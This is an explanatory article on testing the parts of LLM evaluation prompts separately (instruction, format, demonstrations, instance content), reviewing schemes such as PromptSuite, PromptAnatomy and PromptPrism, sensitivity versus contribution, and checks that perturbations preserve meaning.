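# Testing the components of a prompt separately: instruction, format, demonstrations and instance content

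## The four components of an evaluation prompt

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces more text to follow it. To find out what a model can do, researchers give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. That count depends partly on how they word the questions and lay them out. Researchers can study this dependence by testing the components of a prompt separately. They divide the prompt, which is the text given to the model, into parts with different functions, change one part while keeping the others fixed, and record what happens to the score.

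### How a test runs

The prompt is the whole text that a model receives before it answers. A test set consists of items, each a question or case with its correct answer. For every item, software builds a prompt, sends it to the model and compares the output with the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two agree. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures for choosing items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its output. An accuracy figure therefore describes a model together with a protocol, though people usually quote it as if it described the model alone.

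A prompt may contain solved examples, known as demonstrations, before the item that the model has to answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, is the source of the standard terms. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several (for GPT-3, typically 10 to 100). The model gets no further training in any of these cases, because the demonstrations are just text in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a test set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues remarked that the zero-shot setting is in some cases "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form the answer should take. For example, someone asked only for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash has to guess which columns to include.

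### Base models and instruction-tuned models

How much help a model needs from its prompt depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a bare question, it may answer or it may add a second question, since lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on requests paired with suitable responses, so it will normally treat the question as a request. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of training for one family of models. They first train a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), followed by two shorter stages of the same kind. They then train it on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good answers. This produces an Instruct version,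 which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first.

Testers prompt base models differently from models that have had later training. For the Olmo 3 base models, Ettinger and colleagues put five demonstrations before each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and eight before each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For models with later training, zero-shot testing (no demonstrations) is common. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) follows the settings published for Olmo 3 Think, which make every task zero-shot and place it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The last line of the prompt may also differ. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ended prompts for base models with words to complete, "the correct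 answer is:", and prompts for instruction-tuned models with a direct question.

Base models do not always need demonstrations. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports GSM8K results for several base models, counting a problem as solved if at least one of twenty attempts was correct. The base version of Qwen3-14B solved 97.7% of the problems without demonstrations and 96.2% with them. A smaller Llama model improved from 56.7% without demonstrations to 73.9% with them.

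### The PromptSuite scheme

Habba, Dahan and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSuite*, proposed a division of the prompt into four components. PromptSuite is a software package, first released in July 2025, that takes an existing test set and generates many versions of its prompts. Habba and colleagues put the scheme together from earlier studies, which had found effects of particular parts of the prompt on performance. The four components are:

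- the instruction, which states the task;
- the prompt format, meaning the field labels, separators, spacing and order into which content goes;
- the demonstrations;
- the instance content, which is the text of the item that the model must answer now.

In the package, the user writes the instruction as plain text and the format as a string with named slots, such as {question} and {answer}. The software fills the slots from the data set. The table below shows a small example, adapted from Habba and colleagues' illustration, with one possible change to each component.

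| Component | Text in the example | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the following question. | Answer the question. |
| Prompt format | Q: {question} A: {answer} | QUESTION \|\| {question} ANSWER \|\| {answer} |
| Demonstrations | Who wrote A Doll's House? Henrik Ibsen | A different solved example, on the genre of Antigone |
| Instance content | Who wrote Romeo and Juliet? | The same question after a sentence about the play's plot |

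With the answer on a line of its own, the assembled prompt looks like this:

```
Answer the following question.

Q: Who wrote A Doll's House?
A: Henrik Ibsen

Q: Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?
A:
```

The last slot is empty because filling it is the model's job. The format appears twice, once in the demonstration, with both slots full, and once around the instance. With five demonstrations it would appear six times. So an experimenter who changes the format changes text in several places at once:

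```
Answer the following question.

QUESTION || Who wrote A Doll's House?
ANSWER || Henrik Ibsen

QUESTION || Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?
ANSWER ||
```

The wording of the instruction, the solved example and the item is unchanged, and the correct answer is still William Shakespeare. Changing only the format in this way is a meaning-preserving perturbation of one component, and it produces a new variant of the prompt.

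Adding a demonstration to a prompt supplies both a solved case and an example of the layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the two. The researchers gave base models three demonstrations, either with their lists and emphasis marks intact or with those marks removed and the content unchanged.

The scheme suits tests where one prompt leads to one answer that software can score. Habba and colleagues say that PromptSuite does not currently support multi-turn conversations.

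### What a single score leaves open

Suppose a model gets 60% of a test set right with the prompt above. We can't tell from the score alone why the other 40% were marked wrong. The model may lack the knowledge, or it might have got some of those items right with a different instruction or different labels around the question. It may also have given correct answers in a form that the scoring software didn't recognise.

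Bondielli and colleagues offer some evidence for this worry. They turned each multiple-choice question into a set of plain statements, one per option, and checked whether the model assigned the highest likelihood to the true one, without giving it the question or any instruction. Across 95 models, the smaller ones often did substantially worse when prompted with the question than on the statements, while large models did much better when prompted. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that prompted accuracy mixes the model's support for the correct answer with its ability to express that support in the requested form. The two tasks are not equally hard, so the gap doesn't directly measure hidden knowledge, but it does make it risky to conclude from a low prompted score that a model simply lacks the knowledge.

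*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a starker case of the scoring problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small instruction-tuned models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy was 79.6% under their ordinary prompts but fell to 14.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The scoring software looked for the answer letter at the start of the output, where the models had begun to reason. When Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same outputs with software that searched for the stated answer, average accuracy rose to 75.5%.

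An obvious remedy is to try many prompts. Habba and colleagues tried up to 25 variants for each of 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 20% to 50%. By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, found no significant difference in any model's accuracy between three conditions: no added prompt, an expert persona, and a constrained format. The frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, stayed between 97% and 99%. Scores that high leave little room for a prompt to improve them, though a bad prompt could still have lowered them. The result is weaker for the small models, whose scores varied too much to establish that the conditions were equivalent.

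Trying many prompts shows how far a score can move, but not necessarily what moved it. Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy over four prompts, leaving out the step-by-step one. On ARC-Challenge, the gap was about 5 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 37 for Gemma-3-4B, two models of nearly the same size. We cannot tell from these prompts what caused Gemma-3-4B's larger gap, because several components differ between any two of them. One prompt opens with an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question and closes with a request for the letter only. Another rewords the instruction, lists the permitted letters and changes the labels. A third adds three demonstrations and uses a different instruction again. The fourth has no instruction and ends with "The answer is:".

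Changing one component of a prompt at a time shows how that component affects the results. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests every model on three variants of each prompt that differ only in the opening instruction line. The input, the output format constraint and the final "Answer:" stay the same, so a difference in results for the same input can be attributed to the instruction line. Habba and colleagues applied the same logic to all four components in turn and found that the component with the largest effect varied with the model and the task. If most of the variation in results comes from the choice of demonstrations, for instance, testing twenty paraphrases of the instruction is largely a waste of computing time.

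### Sensitivity and contribution

Experiments can measure a component's sensitivity and its contribution. Sensitivity is how much results vary when the component changes in ways that leave the task and the correct answer the same. Contribution is how much performance the model gains from having the component, or loses when an experimenter removes it or destroys its meaning.

The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let A(c) be the model's accuracy when the component is in state c and the rest of the prompt is fixed. Let c₀ be the original wording, c₁ to cₘ a set of alternatives with the same meaning, and ∅ the state in which the component is missing. Then, in their simplest forms,

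sensitivity = the largest of A(c₀), …, A(cₘ) minus the smallest

contribution = A(c₀) − A(∅)

The first quantity could also be another measure of spread, such as the standard deviation. Either way, it doesn't use A(∅), and the second quantity doesn't use the alternative wordings, so neither determines the other.

Suppose a zero-shot prompt asks a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and its format contains only the neutral labels "Text:" and "Output:". Four wordings of the instruction give accuracies between 89% and 91%. Without any instruction, nothing in the prompt indicates that the task is classification, so the model summarises some reviews and continues others, and accuracy drops to nearly zero. The instruction's sensitivity is 2 points and its contribution is about 90 points. An experimenter would therefore report that the instruction hardly matters or that almost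 everything depends on it, depending on whether they only reworded it or only deleted it.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a model scores 70% with no demonstrations, and 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% with five different sets of demonstrations. On average the demonstrations don't change the score, but the choice of set can change it by up to 20 points.

A component's contribution also depends on what else the prompt contains. In the assembled example about Romeo and Juliet, deleting "Answer the following question." would probably have little effect, because the demonstration already shows a question with its answer underneath. Deleting the demonstration as well would leave a base model with much less information about the task.

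Some published experiments measure a component's contribution and others measure sensitivity to changes in it, but readers often compare the results as if they measured the same thing. The rise from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA is a contribution, because Brown and colleagues compared prompts with and without demonstrations. Habba and colleagues measure sensitivity when they change which demonstrations appear, how many there are and in what order. They call their study of single components an "ablation", which in machine learning usually means removing something, although all of their perturbations preserve meaning. Karmakar and Chatterjee combine both kinds of change in a single figure, since three of their four prompts reword the instruction and the fourth removes it. Two papers can therefore seem to disagree about whether instructions matter when both are right about the same model, because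 one deleted the instruction and the other paraphrased it.

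## Where one component ends and the next begins

To reword or delete one component of a prompt, an experimenter has to decide which words belong to it. This was easy with the Romeo and Juliet prompt, because its instruction, format, demonstration and question were separate pieces to begin with. Many other prompts are written as continuous text, with nothing to mark where the instruction ends. An experimenter can either build prompts from a template, which sets the boundaries in advance, or label the parts of finished prompts.

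### Building from a template

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, set out the template method exactly. Their prompts have the form

instruction + p(D₁) + p(D₂) + … + p(Dₙ) + p(Dₙ₊₁)

Here p is the prompt format, D₁ to Dₙ are the demonstrations, Dₙ₊₁ is the item the model must answer, and each plus sign stands for the same spacing, such as a line break. Each component is a separate input to the software, so an experimenter can replace one without searching for it in the text.

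The format p is built from fields. A basic field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for text. Joining two fields with a pair of vertical bars gives "Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>". Sclar and colleagues wrote the rules for building formats by hand and checked that the rules could reproduce the formats of more than 100 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with human-written instructions. They allowed the capitalisation of a descriptor to change but not its wording, because a new word might change the meaning.

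A template fixes the boundaries between components, but someone still has to choose them. If a user types "Answer the question. Reply with one letter." into the instruction slot, PromptSuite treats both sentences as instruction, even though the second could be classed as format.

### Labelling a finished prompt

Templates are no help with prompts that already exist as plain text. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, a paper presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, describe a labelling procedure called PromptAnatomy. It uses five labels: role, directive (the main instruction or question), additional information, output formatting, and examples. The steps are:

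1. Split the prompt into sentences at full stops and question marks.
2. For each sentence, collect up to two sentences before it and two after it.
3. Give a language model the sentence with this context, and ask it to assign one or more of the five labels.
4. Find any sentences that still have no label, and classify them again with the same context.
5. Wrap each sentence in tags that name its component.
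6. Have people review the result.

The neighbouring sentences are there because a line like "Use the following format" is hard to classify without seeing what follows it.

Zheng and colleagues show two errors that GPT-4o made when asked to label a whole prompt at once, which would be the simpler method. In a prompt that asked how many changes a given password needed to become strong, GPT-4o left out two sentences from the middle, including the one that contained the password. In a prompt that asked for an update to a Python file, it put the file under examples. An experimenter who trusted that label would have altered the instance content while believing that only the demonstrations had changed.

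Zheng and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the label for every sentence in it matched the human one. With the sentence-by-sentence procedure, GPT-4o got every prompt right on all four data sets they used. Gemma3-12B, the weakest of the six models they tried, averaged 88%.

It would be wrong to read 100% as proof that the boundaries are clear.

The four annotators labelled prompts independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion, with a fifth person to decide if necessary, so the reported 100% agreement among them probably describes the labels after discussion. Each annotator spent two to three hours on a data set, or about seven to eleven seconds per prompt if that covered all 1,000 prompts. The sentence in the password prompt that begins "Calculate the minimum number of operations" is a directive in the paper's reference labelling but additional information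 in its published data set. Both labels are defensible, because the sentence states the task but an earlier sentence has already stated it.

Applied literally, splitting at full stops would cut a Python file at every dot in a module name. It also misses line breaks and field labels, which are most of what an experimenter needs to find to change the format.

Labelling can also be a first step towards a template. *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to extract the role, background, requirements, example and output format from 1,150 finished prompts. Each part was stored in its own file, with a main file that reassembles the full prompt. An experimenter can then replace a part as easily as in any template. But the rebuilt prompt has a new layout and may put the parts in a new order, so the baseline score should come from the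 rebuilt prompt, not the original.

### How the schemes differ

Researchers have divided prompts differently depending on what they wanted to do with the parts. In *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model performs when part of its prompt is missing or meaningless. They separated each demonstration's input from its label (the answer) so that they could corrupt either one alone. They also distinguished the task instruction at the top of the prompt from an inline instruction, a short question that follows every input.

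*Beyond Prompt Content* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) aims to find the highest-scoring prompt. Its method, Content-Format Integrated Prompt Optimization, uses a language model to rewrite the content and a search procedure to try out layouts. *PromptPrism* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general scheme with three levels: whose message a piece of text belongs to, what the text is for, and which characters mark it off. The scheme records where each component starts and ends, so researchers can move a component and reassemble the prompt.

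| Scheme | Parts | Where the item's text goes | Where the layout goes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSuite | Instruction, prompt format, demonstrations, instance content | Instance content | Prompt format | Generate many variants of a test set's prompts |
| Shivagunde and colleagues | Task instruction, inline instruction, demonstration input, demonstration label | Outside the four parts | Not a separate part | Measure the effect of removing or corrupting a part |
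| PromptAnatomy (Zheng and colleagues) | Role, directive, additional information, output formatting, examples | Directive | Not a separate part | Find the parts most vulnerable to attack |
| Content-Format Integrated Prompt Optimization (Liu and colleagues) | Content: task instruction, task detail, output format, few-shot examples, query. Format: query format, prompt renderer | Query | Query format for examples and query, prompt renderer for the whole | Search for the prompt with the highest score |
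| PromptPrism (Jeoung and colleagues) | Mainly instruction, contextual information, output constraints, tools, user request | User request, or contextual information for a text to summarise | A separate syntactic level | Improve prompts, describe data sets, test sensitivity |

The third column matters most when comparing results. PromptAnatomy counts both the sentence "Now complete the question" and the question itself as part of the directive. Deleting the directive therefore deletes the question, and the model can be right only by luck. Shivagunde and colleagues keep the question when they remove the task instruction. A large drop in performance in the first case and a small one in the second would not be conflicting evidence about instructions, because the experimenters removed different things.

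### Hard cases

Comparing prompts across a whole test set is a rough way to classify each piece of text. Text that differs from item to item is instance content. Text that recurs around every item, including the solved ones, is format. Text that appears only once in the prompt, and is the same for every item, is usually instruction. This settles most cases, though some text serves two functions.

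In the four-component scheme, "Reply with one letter" is part of the instruction, because it appears once and tells the model what to do. Prompt format is the layout of the prompt, whereas this sentence is about the answer. Liu and colleagues likewise count the requested output format as content. It is still worth keeping such a sentence separate from the rest of the instruction, because the scoring software relies on it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* handled this well by changing only the opening line and leaving the output constraint alone.

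Sentences about the output can also contain part of the task. In one of the prompts Zheng and colleagues labelled, the model has to judge whether an answer addresses a question. The output formatting component is an instruction to output "yes" if it does and "no" if it doesn't. Deleting that instruction removes the definitions of "yes" and "no" as well as the required format.

In a multiple-choice exam, the text of the answer options belongs to the item, because it changes with every question and determines which answer is correct. The letters in front of the options are format. Sclar and colleagues treat them that way, with one setting for the characters (letters or Roman numerals) and another for what surrounds them, such as round or square brackets. In *DOVE*, a data set of model predictions under many prompt variations, Habba, Arviv and colleagues also list these markers as a dimension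 separate from instruction wording. In a classification task, by contrast, every item has the same options. Shivagunde and colleagues' prompt for classifying tweets lists six emotions in the task instruction, so there the options are part of the instruction.

PromptAnatomy gives a role sentence, such as "You are a medical expert", its own label, whereas Jeoung and colleagues place it under instruction. The choice matters little if the sentence only names a persona, but role sentences often do more. One of Zheng and colleagues' role sentences casts the model as a "relevance tester" that has to decide whether an answer relates to its question, which is a complete statement of the task. If an experimenter deletes the directive from that prompt and the score does not fall, the role sentence may be the reason. It is therefore sensible to check every other component for a restatement of the task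 before concluding that an instruction is unnecessary.

Repeated text is the hardest to assign to a component. In the tweet prompt, "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?" follows each of the four demonstration inputs and the final tweet. It recurs around every item, as format does, but it functions as an instruction. Shivagunde and colleagues treat it as a separate component, and they found that it usually helped more than the task instruction did. A one-word field label can also function as an instruction. Changing "Output:" to "Emotion:" before every answer is a small edit to the format that also indicates the task. This is a reason to change only a label's capitalisation, as Sclar and colleagues do, when measuring the effect of layout.

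### Edits that must go together

Sometimes a change to one component makes another component wrong. Consider this prompt:

```
Reply with A or B.

Question: Is a whale a fish or a mammal?
A. Fish
B. Mammal
Answer: B

Question: Is a bat a bird or a mammal?
A. Mammal
B. Bird
Answer:
```

To replace the letters with the Roman numerals I and II, an experimenter must change the two letters in front of the whale options and the two in front of the bat options. The demonstration's answer must change from B to II, or it will point to an option that no longer exists. The instruction must become "Reply with I or II". Outside the prompt, the stored correct answer for the bat question must change from A to I.

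If the experimenter switches the format to numerals but forgets to update the instruction, the model receives contradictory directions, and a drop in accuracy could come from the contradiction instead of the numerals. Sclar and colleagues' software therefore rewrites the instruction to match the format's characters. This edit changes text in several components, but it counts as one perturbation of the format because it implements a single formatting decision. Improving the instruction's wording at the same time would be a second perturbation.

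A scoring program that only checks whether the output begins with the correct answer would accept "II" when the answer is "I". It would then mark "Bird" as correct for the bat, and the numerals would appear to have raised the model's accuracy.

Sclar and colleagues impose other joint changes to keep formats natural. If two separators are the same in the original, such as the colons after "Passage" and "Answer", they have to change together. If the fields share a line, no label may have a line break after it. Removing demonstrations can also require removing a line that introduces them, such as "Here are some examples:". Liu and colleagues treat that line as an optional part of the few-shot examples, so it can be removed with them.

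### Prompts in deployed software

The four-component scheme fits test sets, in which the task stays the same while the items change. Prompts in working software are often more complicated. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public Python code on GitHub. They used a language model to split the prompts into blocks and assign each block one of 42 functions, such as stating a restriction or describing the input.

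The average prompt had 6.85 blocks. Only 18.2% of blocks stated the central task, and the rest gave supporting guidance, such as on style, limits and output. Nearly 14% of the prompts contained five or more constraints, and some contained as many as 155. PromptSuite would put most of this text into the instruction. An experimenter could then find that rewording the instruction changes the results without learning which rule was responsible, so the instruction in prompts like these needs subdividing before the experiment starts.

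The line between instruction and instance content also varies between applications. Basmov and colleagues looked at prompts with a question or main task. The software supplied it at run time in 70% of cases, and the developer had written it into the prompt in the other 30%. Supporting material, such as a document to summarise, was added at run time in 94% of cases. So in some applications the sentence that states the task is itself an input, and the fixed instruction may be little more than a request to answer the user.

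These figures are approximate. An expert checked 100 prompts and found that 89.8% of the labels for a block's function were correct. Some errors came from failing to split a complex block, so the true number of blocks may be higher. The collection also leaves out closed-source software and covers only two common ways of writing prompts in Python.

About 64% of the prompts had two messages, nearly always a system message followed by a user message. The system message usually holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user message contains the current input, much like a template's fixed text and slots. A developer can also move an instruction from the system message to the user message without changing its wording. PromptSuite's four components don't capture this choice, but PromptPrism can record it because its first level labels each piece of text by the role of the message it is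 in.

Tool descriptions are harder to classify. They tell a model which programs it can call and what inputs each one needs, so they work partly as instructions, and they often follow a strict layout. Jeoung and colleagues treat them as a separate component, which made up 32.87% of the labelled components in a data set of function-calling prompts, almost as much as instructions at 34.19%. Folding tool descriptions into one of PromptSuite's components would hide a large part of such prompts, so a fifth component is better.

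PromptSuite doesn't support conversations with several turns, and Basmov and colleagues exclude them, along with prompts for agents that call tools repeatedly. Jeoung and colleagues include conversations, but they label only the last user message and treat everything before it as history. Even so, the labels were less dependable for conversations. Two people scored how completely the labels covered the text, and their scores had a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.98 for the function-calling prompts.

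The main difficulty is that the model writes part of the later prompt itself, which better labels would not change. If an experimenter rewords the first message, the model's first reply may change, and the user's next message may no longer make sense. The experimenter can instead replay a recorded conversation with only one message changed, but the model then has to continue from replies it might never have given.

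## Choosing changes for each component and checking that the task is unchanged

To measure sensitivity to each component, an experimenter has to change it without changing the task or the correct answer. Software can produce thousands of candidate changes, but some accidentally alter the task, so it is sensible to check at least a sample before running the test.

### The usual changes

| Component | Change | Before | After | What it imitates or tests |
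|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Paraphrase | Answer the following question. | Please respond to the question below. | Another author setting the same task |
| Instruction | One word | Write a word that excludes the letter L. | Write a word that lacks the letter L. | Dependence on a particular word |
| Prompt format | Separator | Question: | Question - | Arbitrary choices in laying out a test |
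| Prompt format | Case | Question: | QUESTION: | The same |
| Prompt format | Spacing | Answer label on the next line | Answer label after a blank line | The same |
| Demonstrations | Order | Example A, example B | Example B, example A | Dependence on position |
| Demonstrations | Selection | Examples A and B | Examples C and D | Luck in drawing examples from a pool |
| Demonstrations | Number | Two examples | Four examples | How much the model gains from more examples |
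| Instance content | Typos | What best describes skin? | Whaft best describeSS skin? | Careless typing |
| Instance content | Irrelevant context | Who wrote Romeo and Juliet? | Many tourists visit Verona. Who wrote Romeo and Juliet? | Inputs in which most of the text is beside the point |

PromptSuite paraphrases instructions with a language model, using a method from an earlier experiment. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for new instructions in three ways: by rewording the original, by describing the task and then writing instructions from the description, and by splitting that second process into three calls and adding solved examples. An annotator read all 5,044 results and rejected about 13% of them. Writing from a description was the most reliable method on simple word tasks (96% correct) and the least reliable on harder reasoning tasks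 (81%). So paraphrases need checking on each new test set, even if the method worked well on another.

Format changes need no language model, because simple rules can replace a colon or capitalise a label. PromptSuite can also shuffle multiple-choice options, and it then updates the stored answer to match. For irrelevant context, it uses a language model to write text that is related to the item but doesn't hint at the answer.

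*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an open-source IBM package with a much longer catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families. The typo example in the table is one of Tran's. Each call applies a single perturbation to whatever text the user supplies, so passing in only the question leaves the other components unchanged. Some changes are invisible to a reader, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, which gives the model a different character. Eight of the perturbations, including some that insert hidden instructions, fall outside Tran's definition of a robustness test.

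### Whether new demonstrations preserve the task

Habba and colleagues class every edit to the demonstrations as meaning-preserving. This is usually right for reordering, since the model still receives the same solved examples. But drawing different examples gives the model different information, which is a bigger change than new wording or a new separator.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test from Meta, counts a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. Suppose a prompt's only instruction is "Label each review" and it has two demonstrations, a favourable review labelled "good" and a hostile one labelled "bad". Replacing the hostile review with a second favourable one removes the word "bad" from the prompt. The model may then answer "negative" for a hostile review, which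 exact-match scoring marks as wrong. The swap fails the definition because it removes needed information, but it would pass if the instruction named both labels.

Whether swapping demonstrations preserves the task therefore depends on how much of the task the rest of the prompt already specifies. An experimenter can make swaps fairer by stating the labels in the instruction and drawing every set of demonstrations from the same pool with the same mix of labels. Even then, the swaps measure sensitivity to which examples the model sees, which shouldn't be averaged with sensitivity to wording. Changing the number of demonstrations is even less like rewording, because going from two to four always adds information. Its effect is closer to a contribution than to a sensitivity.

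In PromptSuite's documentation, Habba and colleagues describe one sampling setting that gives every item the same examples and changes only their order, and another that draws new examples in a new order for each item and each variant. Under the second setting, a difference between two variants could come from the selection or the order. Lucky and unlucky draws also tend to average out across items, so accuracy will usually vary less between variants than it would with one shared set of examples.

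### When to use a corruption

A model that ignores its instruction will look stable under every paraphrase. To test whether the model uses the instruction at all, an experimenter has to delete it or replace it with random words. The equivalent test for demonstrations is to attach wrong answers to the examples.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both kinds of change to test models that grade other models' answers. Its software paraphrases an answer, which should not change the grade, and separately rewrites the answer to break the grading rules, which should reverse the grade. A grader that approved everything would pass the first test but fail the second.

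Corruptions need separate checks, the first being whether another component restates the task. If an edit gives the instruction a new meaning, for example by inserting "not", the stored answer must change too. Deleting text shortens the prompt, while replacing it with random words can keep the length about the same, so running both helps separate the effect of lost meaning from the effect of length.

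### Three checks compared

| | PromptSuite | Brittlebench | perturber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes checked | Model-written paraphrases of instructions | Typos, dropped function words, merged words and split words in test questions | All 11 families |
| Sample | 100 paraphrases | 2,400 pairs | 313 pairs made from six texts |
| Who judged | Two people | GPT-5, with three experts on a smaller sample | Llama-3.3-70B, alongside a measure of edit size |
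| Criterion | The instruction keeps its meaning | The correct answer is the same and no crucial information is missing | The two texts mean the same |
| Result | 96% faithful | 99.8% kept all crucial information | From 1.00 for formatting to 0.74 for word-level noise, and lower for some other families |

The two PromptSuite annotators agreed on 95% of the paraphrases, yet their Cohen's kappa was only 0.593. Kappa compares the agreement two people reached with the agreement expected if each had accepted and rejected at random, at their own usual rates:

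κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Habba and colleagues give only the summary figures, but a single set of counts for 100 paraphrases fits both. The annotators both accepted 91 paraphrases and both rejected 4, and the same annotator alone rejected the other 5. Their acceptance rates were therefore 96% and 91%. Chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.91 + 0.04 × 0.09, or about 0.877, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), or 0.593.

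When two people accept nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither is paying attention. The informative cases are the nine paraphrases that at least one annotator rejected, and both rejected only four of those. The 96% acceptance rate is the more lenient annotator's. Requiring both to accept a paraphrase lowers it to 91%.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example with 60 eyes and 88% agreement. Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all the shared verdicts were "yes", and 0.77 when they were evenly divided. Mizrahi and colleagues had 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.491 on their harder tasks. A low kappa in this situation means that the sample contained too few bad paraphrases to show whether the annotators could recognise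 them, not that the paraphrases are bad.

Romanou and colleagues dealt with this when they had three annotators rate GPT-4o's paraphrases on a five-point scale. They included deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, so that the annotators would have something to reject. Kappa was 0.781, but this version counts near misses as partial agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.593.

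The 99.8% comes from a different part of Brittlebench. GPT-5 found five failures in 2,400 pairs, which covered six test sets and the four word-level edits most likely to damage a question. The main text says the judging covered every type of change, but the appendix gives this count for those four. I would be wary of the 99.8% because of its supporting numbers.

The experts labelled 35 pairs for each combination of test set and edit. They agreed with one another on 89% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 94%. If nearly every pair were sound and the experts could tell, they would have agreed with one another almost always. Since GPT-5 hardly ever reported a problem, most of its disagreements with the experts were probably over pairs where only the experts saw one. If GPT-5 reported problems as rarely on the experts' sample as on its own, the experts' preservation rate would be nearer 94%.

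Tran's check combines a model judge with edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. Changing "color" to "colour" takes one insertion, and dividing by the length of the longer word gives a distance of about 0.17. A judge would correctly label two almost identical texts as having the same meaning, so a high same-meaning rate is informative only if edit distance shows that the text has changed. Median edit distance was 0.13 for character changes and as high as 0.52 for model-written rewrites.

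As a control, Tran scored the perturbations that change content on purpose. The judge called those pairs the same only 15% of the time, so it can evidently detect large differences in meaning. It is less reliable on odd-looking text, since it gave low scores to lookalike characters and similar edits that a person could easily read. A low rate can therefore reflect either a change in meaning or a judging error. The 0.74 figure is also rough because it comes from only six source texts, and Tran presents the scores as a demonstration that the mechanism works.

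Brittlebench and perturber seem to disagree about word-level noise, at 99.8% and 74%, and much of the gap may come from their different criteria. Brittlebench requires only that the correct answer still be obvious, which can be true even of a question full of typos. That criterion is more useful for an experiment that scores answers against a key, though it can't detect a change in difficulty.

### How the checks fail

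The PromptSuite annotators rejected a paraphrase that changed "sentiment" to "emotional tone". A reviewer who calls a film heartbreaking and magnificent has a positive opinion but a sorrowful tone, so the paraphrase could change the correct label. The annotators also rejected paraphrases that dropped a role sentence such as "you are an expert in QA". An experimenter who missed this deletion would attribute its effect to rewording.

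Editing small words can change the answer to a quantitative question. Romanou and colleagues traced failures to edits that split "greater than" or deleted words such as "of" and "to". For example, deleting "to" from "The price fell to $20" changes its meaning. Edits can also change numbers. The Python package qstn has a function for swapping adjacent letters, but it doesn't check that the characters are letters, so it can turn 31 into 13.

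A program can catch some of these errors with little effort. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes one that compares the numbers in each paraphrase with those in the original and requests new paraphrases until they match. This check would catch the swapped digits but not the missing "to".

Model judges make errors that a person would spot at once. In one of Tran's examples, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used one model to reword test questions and another to judge whether someone who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. One accepted rewording turns a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions. The paper prints it with a gap in the middle, and the printed text contains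 no measurements. If the full version also lacks them, Phi-4 was wrongly marked as incorrect for replying that it had insufficient information. Thakur and colleagues got similar results with other models as writer and judge, but they acknowledge that this shows agreement among models, not with people.

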